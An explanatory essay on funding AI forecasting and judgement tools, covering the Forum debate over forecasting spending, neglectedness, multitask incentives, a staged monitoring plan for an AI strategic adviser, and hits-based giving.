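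*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is an Effective Altruism Forum post by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market. It estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, without clear evidence that it led to better decisions. It argues that if forecasts were really useful, funders would mostly pay forecasting teams to answer important questions, but the money has gone to platforms and tools. Some people defend the spending as hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. According to the post, that approach works only if funders stop when the successes don't come.

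The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who declares a conflict of interest, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American national security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. The chief executive gives one public example, the institute's forecast that most existing AI benchmarks would be saturated within a few years, which helped inspire a Coefficient Giving programme for better benchmarks. The chief executive also argues that the right comparison is with think tanks and other research organisations, whose benefits are spread out and hard to measure.

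The reply makes it plausible that forecasting has had some influence, but that influence may not have been beneficial. One commenter objected that the AI companies' policies aren't very good, and that forecasters who underestimate the danger could have made them worse. The chief executive admits to being underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters have predicted AI progress, and to being quite unsure whether the research will have enough impact. Much of the money in dispute went to human forecasting, so a poor return on it wouldn't prove that AI forecasters are a bad investment. The chief executive thinks AI forecasters may soon be over 100 times cheaper and faster than human ones, and they would let officials ask exactly the question they need answered.

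In the value model, this is a dispute about v. Anyone can measure a forecaster's accuracy, but measuring whether that accuracy helps a government may be as hard as judging treaty advice. If only three of the ten departments ever change a decision because of a forecast, v falls from 10 to 3 and the forecaster's return falls from 17.6 to 5.3, below the judgement tool's 9. Departments could also ignore the judgement tool. A funder who prefers checkable targets should therefore ask for evidence that somebody wants the answers. Coefficient Giving's criteria credited evidence of demand from people who make high-stakes decisions.

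### Neglected targets first

In the example, a successful judgement tool is worth 18 × 10 = 180 units, compared with 20 for a successful forecaster. If we ignore harm and early stopping, the judgement tool is the better grant as long as its chance of success is above 6.7%. If carry-over from commercial training is weak, the lead could be much longer than 18 months, and a smaller chance would be enough.

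Others may have avoided the judgement tool's goal because it can't be achieved. If that possibility lowers the tool's chance of success from 10% to 5%, its expected benefit falls to 9 units, and a 5% chance of undetected harm would cancel that benefit.

*Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another forum post, works out when neglect is a good sign. In its model, the value of a little extra money is

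(perceived value + unknown value) ÷ money that others already spend

Perceived value is the funder's estimate of how important and tractable the area is. Unknown value is whatever the funder has missed, and it can be negative. Suppose two areas both have a perceived value of 20, and others spend $10 million on one and $1 million on the other. If the funder has missed nothing, extra money does 2 units of good in the crowded area (20 ÷ 10) and 20 in the neglected one (20 ÷ 1).

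But the other funders may know, for example, that the crowded area is worth 30 and the neglected one 10. Extra money then does 3 units of good in the crowded area and 10 in the neglected one, so the neglected area's advantage shrinks from tenfold to about threefold. If the other funders were perfectly informed and shared the foundation's values, they would keep moving money until every area they funded offered the same return. Neglect would then not help the foundation choose among those areas, and an area with no funding would usually be a bad choice.

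The post recommends looking for causes that are neglected "for reasons other than their impact", such as other funders caring less about the results. Companies avoid some tools, such as public forecasts of catastrophic risks, for lack of customers, which doesn't matter to a foundation. They avoid others, such as a treaty adviser, because it's hard to tell whether the tool works, and that is just as much of a problem for a foundation. A refusal from another foundation with similar aims is more worrying than a lack of interest from companies, and it would be worth calling to ask why.

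The post also questions whether diminishing returns are as common in charity as people assume. In a competitive market, a company whose costs fall as it grows has a reason to keep growing until they stop falling. A research institute in the same position may be unable to convince donors to fund its growth, so it could stay small even though its next million would do more good than its last.

In the comments, a critic cited evidence that research gets harder as a field grows. The post's author answered that this evidence measures percentage growth. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. For the foundation, the number of departments that use a tool well matters more than the percentage growth in that number, so the author's point probably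 applies here. But one example from computer chips isn't enough to tell whether the second judgement tool will be worth more than the first.

Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, notes that importance, tractability and neglectedness are no longer a quick rule of thumb when they are defined strictly enough for their product to equal the expected value. *Against neglectedness* goes further, arguing that even a brief look at a cause is much better evidence than how neglected it is, and that the usual framework gives too little weight to the people who would do the work. These doubts don't mean that a funder should ignore what others are doing.

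When comparing two specific proposals, the funder can directly estimate the months gained (m) and the chance of success (p). Neglect affects both estimates. It increases m because nobody else will build the tool soon, and it may reduce p because others may have had good reasons not to try. Counting neglect again as a separate bonus therefore seems like a mistake.

### Better checking first

A foundation could also pay for benchmarks, datasets and evaluations that help other people build judgement tools. Suppose a new evaluation raises a judgement tool's chance of success from 10% to 15%, because its developers can see which versions are better, and halves the chance of undetected harm to 2.5%. The tool's value rises from 9 units to

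(0.15 × 18 × 10) − (0.025 × 18 × 10) = 22.5

The evaluation adds 13.5 units, which is more than the value of an ordinary grant for a judgement tool. If the evaluation has a 50% chance of working, its expected value is 6.75 units per team that uses it. That makes it a slightly worse grant than the tool if only one team uses it, but with four teams it is worth 27 units, three times as much as the tool.

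Some useful checks don't need a known right answer. Coefficient Giving suggests asking a model to explain its answer and then changing the factor it cites. Suppose the tool that weighs studies of a reading programme gives a large trial little weight, and its explanation is that the trial was badly run. A researcher could change the description so that the trial was well run and ask again. If the tool still gives the trial little weight, the explanation was wrong. The test can't establish the right weight, but it could expose a tool whose stated reasons don't affect its answers, and it would work just as well on treaty advice.

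Coefficient Giving also suggests measuring how well informed people are after using a tool. Finnveden, in Forethought, proposes a similar experiment. People talk to an AI system about one topic, then answer questions about related topics. If they do worse than people who never talked to it, the system may be misleading them. The experiment addresses undetected harm directly, but only on related questions that have answers.

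The greatest risk is that nobody uses the evaluation. Even a charity that wants to use it may find it too expensive to run. A foundation can reduce this risk by asking several teams in advance whether they would use the evaluation and what it would have to measure. It could also require the teams that receive its grants for tools to use the evaluation, which guarantees at least a few users.

An evaluation can also become too easy to be useful. The forecasters' prediction about existing benchmarks suggests that many won't last, though Finnveden hopes a good one would inspire work for a long time. Top scores on a judgement benchmark would be good news if they measured judgement, but developers would then need a harder test. The foundation should budget for new questions each year, since a test that lasts six months will help far fewer projects than one that lasts three years.

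If the evaluation succeeds and companies can measure good strategic advice, a later grant for a strategic adviser would add less, because companies would be more likely to build one anyway. That isn't a reason to reject the evaluation, since the foundation wants the adviser to exist, whoever builds it. But the foundation should plan to spend less on judgement tools once companies start building them.

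Someone who prefers checkable targets could object that funding evaluations delays the benefits. An evaluation helps a government only after somebody has used it to build a better tool, while a forecaster can be useful as soon as it is finished. This objection is strong if the most important decisions will come within a year. It is weaker if they are several years away, because there would still be time to build the tools after the evaluation work.

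### Dividing $10 million

The foundation can use the same numbers to divide a $10 million budget. It gives each million to the area where that million will return the most, and each further million in an area returns 20% less than the one before. The starting case uses the figures above, with early stopping for forecasters, a 5% risk of undetected harm from judgement tools, and one outside team that uses each new evaluation. Each other case changes one assumption. The numbers in brackets are the units returned by the first million.

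| Assumptions | Forecasters | Judgement tools | Better checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6 million (17.6) | $3 million (9) | $1 million (6.75) |
| Companies are faster, so a forecaster gains half a month instead of two | $2 million (4.4) | $5 million (9) | $3 million (6.75) |
| Four outside teams use each evaluation instead of one | $4 million (17.6) | $1 million (9) | $5 million (27) |

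The split in the starting case depends heavily on the risk of undetected harm. Without that risk, the first million for judgement tools would return 18 units, and the foundation would divide its money equally between forecasters and judgement tools and spend nothing on checking. The last few choices in the starting case are nearly ties. Moving the third million for judgement tools to a second evaluation would lose less than half a unit, so the case for the exact split is weak.

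In the second case, forecasting projects still succeed 60% of the time, but they deliver a tool only about two weeks before a commercial one arrives, so each success is worth much less. Judgement tools therefore get the most money, even though they are no better than before. A foundation that believes this case applies should first check that none of the forecasting projects it rejects would produce public forecasts of risks that companies are unlikely to cover.

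In the third case, the number of outside users determines the result. Better checking gets half the budget, and judgement tools get only $1 million because so much of the help for them now comes through the evaluations. This split would be wrong if the promised users never appeared, and their promises are fairly easy to make. A foundation could ask them to contribute staff or test questions before it spends the money.

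A foundation that can't tell which case is right could spend $4 million on forecasters and $3 million on each of the other areas. In these examples, that split achieves at least 92% of the best possible result in every case. Using the split for the starting case would lose about 18% of the possible value if companies turned out to be faster, and about 25% if four teams used each evaluation. A roughly even split would be less safe if one of the areas were worthless, but here it protects well against being wrong about companies or users.

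The foundation also doesn't have to commit all the money at once. In the third case, suppose it spends $5 million on evaluations that its own grantees can also use. If the evaluations work, the first million for judgement tools will return 22.5 units, and the best split of the other $5 million will be $3 million for judgement tools and $2 million for forecasters. If they don't work, the best split will be $1 million for judgement tools and $4 million for forecasters. Either way, the foundation will want to spend at least $1 million on judgement tools and $2 million on forecasters, so it can commit that $3 million now and hold back the remaining $2 million until it knows whether the evaluations work.

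## How to tell whether a funded project worked

Holding money back until a project has results helps only if the foundation can tell good results from bad ones. A funder might measure four things, and a project can do well on one and badly on another.

| What to measure | What it means | Example: a forecaster that helps a government plan treaty votes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | The tool's answers are right | Score its forecasts after each vote |
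| Accuracy of users' beliefs | People who use the tool know more | Ask officials for their own probabilities, with and without the tool |
| Changes in decisions | They act differently | Compare what officials planned to do with what they did |
| Better results | Acting differently turned out well | See whether more treaties pass, and whether they work |

The evidence usually gets weaker further down the table. Suppose the forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.15 on 1,000 votes, while officials working without it average 0.20. That is strong evidence that its output is accurate. Now suppose it gives a treaty only a 30% chance of passing, so the government delays the vote by two months, and the treaty passes. The delay may have saved the treaty, or it may have made no difference. Nobody can hold the earlier vote to find out, so the project's results are almost impossible to check even though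 its output is easy to check.

The benefits also tend to shrink at each step. Out of 100 decisions, the forecaster might know clearly more than the officials on 40. The officials might believe the forecaster on 20 of those and change their plans on five. Three of those changes might lead to a better result, one to a worse result and one to no difference. The accuracy score reflects all 40 cases, although the public benefits in only three.

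Many organisations seem to care little about accuracy. Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011) quotes Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock's observation that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts but little or nothing on analysing how accurate they are. The founder of two companies that run internal prediction markets says that none of their 150 or more clients, which include large companies and government agencies, ever left because the forecasts were inaccurate. He says clients left because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the predictions. He has a reason to blame the customers, since he is describing his own product, but his account fits Gardner and Tetlock's observation.

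A project can also help people without producing very accurate output. In the replies to *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, described investigating a grant that started a forecasting practice at a security think tank. Almost everyone the grantmaker interviewed thought the forecasts mattered less than the work of making them, such as writing useful questions and finding out where colleagues disagreed. The grantmaker also doubted that any important institution would respond differently to a forecast of 65% than to one of 63%. If the grantmaker is right, a funder who measures only accuracy could miss most of the benefit and pay for improvements that nobody uses.

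The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows that a project's output can be measured clearly, at least on near-term questions. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast long-term risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, along with some nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions had resolved by mid-2025, and that the two groups had performed about equally well overall.

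There is also some evidence that the tournament affected a decision. The institute's chief executive writes in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that the institute was told the tournament's forecasts helped inspire Coefficient Giving's benchmark programme, and that the programme's public description cites the tournament. To show that the tournament improved outcomes, someone would also have to find out whether the new benchmarks led to safer AI or wiser policy, and whether Coefficient Giving would have funded them without the tournament.

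### The end of a forecasting fund

Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning is the closest real example of choosing between easy-to-check and hard-to-check targets. The funder planned to spend about $8–10 million, mostly on grants of $100,000 to $1 million lasting six months to two years. It expected AI companies to concentrate on "easy-to-measure tasks of clear economic importance" and wanted to add something they might not provide by default. Even so, it leaned towards forecasting, where it was "more confident" about its plans.

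The funder planned to judge proposals mainly on their chance of success and their possible effect on high-stakes decisions. Its call for proposals suggested ways to measure how accurate the output is and how well informed users become. Reviewers, however, would have to estimate the effect on decisions from the proposal, with help from evidence such as an applicant's experience of working with senior officials.

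The call had closed by 7 February 2026. When Coefficient Giving announced on 25 February that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, it said it would still evaluate the proposals it had received. The fund has been inactive since 30 March, though Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. Neither the announcement nor the fund's page gives a reason for the closure. A commenter on the forum post put the fund's 2025 grants at $15.9 million. The commenter thought the change would make forecasting grants more useful, because they would presumably have to meet the same criteria as the other grants in each fund.

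The forum post, published in 2026 after the closure, contrasted its author's estimate of nearly $100 million spent on forecasting with the more tangible gains from other grants, such as hens that no longer live in cages, lives saved from malaria, and AI laws that have "passed or almost passed".

The total is rough. The post listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, among those that had received millions. A representative of the Centre replied that it had received no such sum and had earned most of its income from clients. The author accepted the correction and explained that he had added up figures from a funder's spreadsheets.

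His comparison is also not quite fair. Saved lives and freed hens are results, but a new law on AI is a decision, and nobody yet knows whether most such laws will do any good. If passing a law counts as a tangible gain, so should a forecast that changes a company's safety policy. The Forecasting Research Institute says its forecasts have done this but can't publish most of the details. Its chief executive also points to citations in the International AI Safety Report and major newspapers, which show that people noticed the research but not that they acted on it.

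Both sides raised conflicts of interest. The institute's chief executive opened the reply by declaring one, and several other defenders of forecasting had jobs or projects in the field. The post's author answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. He argued that his own interests pointed the other way because, as a former top-ranked forecaster, he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful. He also offered to review the private evidence under a confidentiality agreement and said he might change his mind.

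The chief executive says the institute has shown its confidential cases to its funders and let them judge the impact. But a funder who has already paid for a project has a motive to believe it worked. An outside reviewer who signed a confidentiality agreement could instead read the cases, speak to the officials involved, and publish a short verdict without the details.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a smaller forecasting organisation, also wound down in 2026. QURI, which Ozzie Gooen founded in 2019, created Squiggle and maintained Guesstimate, two tools for making estimates that include uncertainty. It will keep its main software running but won't develop new software or do more research. Gooen said he had felt constrained by the budget for computing power and had grown more worried that very powerful AI might arrive soon. Google DeepMind had offered him a job in AI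 safety, and he decided he could do more good there.

These reasons are weak evidence of whether QURI's tools worked. Gooen says that influential researchers still use Guesstimate and Squiggle, and that QURI has enough money for at least four years of basic maintenance. He also says that better language models have changed the case for decision tools like Squiggle. In a reply to a comment, he said that raising money for this kind of work was difficult and that two funders interested in the area had closed their programmes fairly quickly. A funder could count QURI's users, but would have to study their decisions to learn whether the estimates had helped.

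### Paying for the part that is easy to measure

If a funder ties payments to the only part of a project it can measure, the grantee may neglect the rest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how this can happen in their 1991 multitask model, in which a principal (here, the funder) pays an agent (the grantee) who divides effort between several tasks. The principal can't see the effort, only imperfect measures of what it produces, and some tasks may have no measure at all. More effort on one task makes effort on the others harder, for example because the staff have less time and energy left.

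A reward for the measured task therefore has two effects. The agent works harder overall, but also moves effort away from the unmeasured task.

The tool that weighs conflicting studies has both kinds of task. Citation scores measure how accurately it reports the studies, but there is no good score for how well it weighs them. Suppose a team paid a fixed sum would spend five months on each task because it wants the tool to be good. Each increase in the reward for citation scores adds two months of work on reporting and takes one month from weighing. A school choosing a reading programme needs both accurate reporting and good weighing, so let the tool's value be the months spent on reporting multiplied by the months spent on weighing.

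| Reward for citation scores | Months on reporting | Months on weighing | Total months | Value of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Weak | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 |
| Strong | 11 | 2 | 13 | 22 |
| Very strong | 13 | 1 | 14 | 13 |

A weak reward helps, because the extra work on reporting is worth more than the lost month of weighing. A very strong reward nearly halves the tool's value, even though the team works four months longer and its citation score keeps rising. This can happen without anyone cheating, and it differs from Goodhart's law because the citation score could stay perfectly accurate.

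Holmström and Milgrom also analysed an extreme case, in which the agent doesn't care which task it does and the product is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done. Any reward for the measured task then draws all the agent's effort to it, so the principal should pay a fixed sum. One of their examples was paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect their pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

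Another remedy in their paper is to give the tasks to different people. A foundation could pay one team by results for accurate reporting and give another a fixed grant to work on weighing. The strong reward for accuracy wouldn't draw effort away from weighing, because the first team would have no weighing to do. But two teams take more work to coordinate, and someone still has to fit their parts together.

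Grantees aren't exactly like the agents in the model, since many care about the mission and would work on the unmeasured task anyway. But most of them also want another grant. If a foundation renews grants mainly based on forecasting leaderboards, it strongly rewards accuracy, even if the contract never mentions a reward. Teams could easily respond by spending less time explaining forecasts or finding out which questions officials need answered.

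### A monitoring plan for the strategic adviser

The $2 million grant for a strategic adviser, described at the start, is a good test of a monitoring plan because so little of the adviser's work has a known right answer. The foundation could pay the grant in three stages and set aside another $300,000 for an evaluator. The amounts and thresholds are illustrative.

| Stage | Payment | Test | Condition for going on |
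|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (6 months) | $0.3 million | Blind comparison with the best general AI assistant on 200 questions | Experts prefer the adviser on at least 110 |
| Full version (9 months) | $0.7 million | Planted errors and a randomised trial, both in practice exercises | Officials with the adviser catch at least as many errors as officials without it, and experts rate their plans higher |
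| Use in government (15 months) | $1 million | Randomised trial on real decisions | Officials with the adviser change their plans more often, and experts rate the new plans higher |

Paying in stages limits the loss to $300,000 plus the cost of the test if the prototype fails.

In the blind comparison, experts see two answers to the same question without knowing which came from the adviser. The other answer should come from the best general assistant available on the day of the test, because officials could use that assistant without the grant. The adviser passes if it wins at least 110 of the 200 comparisons. If it is no better than the assistant, it has about a 9% chance of passing by luck. If experts would prefer its answers 60% of the time in the long run, it has about a 93% chance of passing. At half an hour per comparison and $100 an hour, the experts' time would cost about $10,000.

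Experts can prefer an answer because it is persuasive, so the evaluator should give both answers the same format and word limit. This removes only some of the clues, and the experts may still share a mistaken view of strategy.

Planted errors help with this, because the evaluator knows where they are. In a practice exercise about a treaty, the evaluator could put a false claim into the briefing papers, such as that a country has ratified an earlier agreement. A good adviser should flag the claim or at least avoid relying on it. The evaluator could also put errors into the adviser's own reports and see whether officials notice. If officials with the adviser miss more errors than officials without it, they may be trusting it too much. The evaluator should plant errors only in exercises, never in live negotiations, and tell the officials about them afterwards.

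The same method gives a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose the evaluator plants 20 errors in a set of reports, and reviewers find 12 of them along with 30 real ones. If they caught the same 60% of the real errors, the reports contained about 50, and 20 are still there. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which puts the number of real errors between 37 and 83. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. This is likely for strategy, where a bad assumption about another government's motives is much harder to notice than a wrong date.

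Neither test shows whether the adviser changes what officials do. A randomised trial can, by giving the tool only to people chosen at random. A researcher connected with the Social Science Prediction Platform, who commented on the forum post, is planning such a trial of how forecasts affect decisions.

The size of a trial depends heavily on what it measures. The tool that weighs conflicting studies is a clear example, because many schools face the same choice. Suppose 20% of schools would pick the better of two reading programmes without the tool and 40% would with it. A trial that measured schools' choices would need about 80 schools in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the better programme raises a school's average reading score by 5 points, the tool raises the average across all schools by only 1 point, because it changes the choice of only one school in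 five. If schools' averages have a standard deviation of about 5 points, a trial that measured reading scores would need about 390 schools in each group to have the same chance of detecting that gain. It would also take longer, because the pupils would need time to learn to read.

A government signs too few treaties for a trial of this kind, but the evaluator could randomise across smaller decisions, such as which briefing to prepare or which country to approach first. The officials would write down their plans before seeing any advice, and the evaluator would later record what they did. It would also help if the officials said in advance what would change their minds, for example that they would delay a vote if its chance of passing fell below 40%. Otherwise, an official who ignores an unwelcome forecast can find a reason afterwards. This design can show whether decisions changed and whether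 independent experts think they improved, but probably not whether the treaty itself turned out better.

A team other than the builder should evaluate the adviser. A builder who picks the test questions can choose ones that suit the tool, perhaps without meaning to. The evaluator should keep the questions secret, report to the foundation, receive the same fee whatever the result, and not depend on the builder for future work. A foundation that makes several such grants could use one evaluator for all of them, which would cost less and make the results easier to compare.

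Before it pays anything, the foundation should write down the conditions for stopping and have the grantee agree to them. By the time a disappointing result arrives, the grantee has staff to pay and the grantmaker has defended the project to colleagues, so both will find it easy to believe that six more months would fix it. The foundation should allow exceptions, for example if the test went wrong, but somebody who wasn't involved in the grant should decide on them.

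A stopping rule is also a reward, so it creates the problem Holmström and Milgrom described. If the project's survival depends on blind comparisons, the team will put more effort into writing answers that experts like. Setting a modest threshold helps, since a team that is confident of passing gains nothing from further effort on the test. Using different tests at different stages also helps, because learning to please experts does little to help the team catch planted errors.

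The foundation can test its own judgement too. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers often give probabilities for the outcomes of their grants and later compare them with what happened. A grantmaker might predict a 40% chance that the adviser passes the blind comparison and a 15% chance that it reaches the last stage. One grant provides little evidence of how accurate such predictions are, but several dozen would show whether the foundation is too hopeful about hard-to-check projects.

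### Hits-based giving

Some funders accept that most of their projects will fail. Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as its expected value was high enough. A $1 million grant with a 10% chance of producing $20 million worth of good produces $2 million worth on average, so ten such grants could be an excellent use of money even though about nine would achieve nothing.

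Venture capital works in a similar way. *High Risk, High Reward Philanthropy* reports that in the most successful funds, about 20% of deals bring in about 90% of the returns, and that 40% of venture deals return less than the original investment. But investors eventually learn from the returns which deals succeeded. The strategic adviser never produces a comparable figure, so a foundation could keep saying that it will be a hit later.

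A strict rule could also end a project that would have succeeded later. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for work on AI safety. The project later became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, whose first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) uses the programme as an example of a grantee that didn't look important at first.

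The letter is a selection of successes, though, and a funder also needs to know how many projects that looked equally unpromising never succeeded. A forum post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often this approach succeeds. A stopping rule based on the student project's size in its first year might have ended it, but one based on whether its fellows went on to work in AI safety might not have. The rule should therefore test the reason for expecting a hit, not whether the project already looks like one.

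A funder also needs a rule for the whole group of grants, since a single failure means little when the chance of success was only 10%. Ten such grants will all fail about 35% of the time, and thirty will all fail about 4% of the time. Suppose a funder initially thinks the true chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After ten failures, the probability that it is 10% drops to about 28%, and after thirty failures to about 5%. The funder could decide at the start to review the area after ten grants and leave it after thirty if none has succeeded.

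Relying on a few hits to justify all the other grants works only if the funder can recognise a failure. In the monitoring plan, an adviser that is no better than a general assistant passes the blind comparison about 9% of the time. If a foundation funded thirty such advisers and used only that test, it would expect about 2.7 apparent successes, almost as many as the three real ones it had hoped for. Requiring advisers to pass a second, independent test that was equally strict would cut that to about 0.24. The foundation should therefore check the apparent hits more carefully than the failures.
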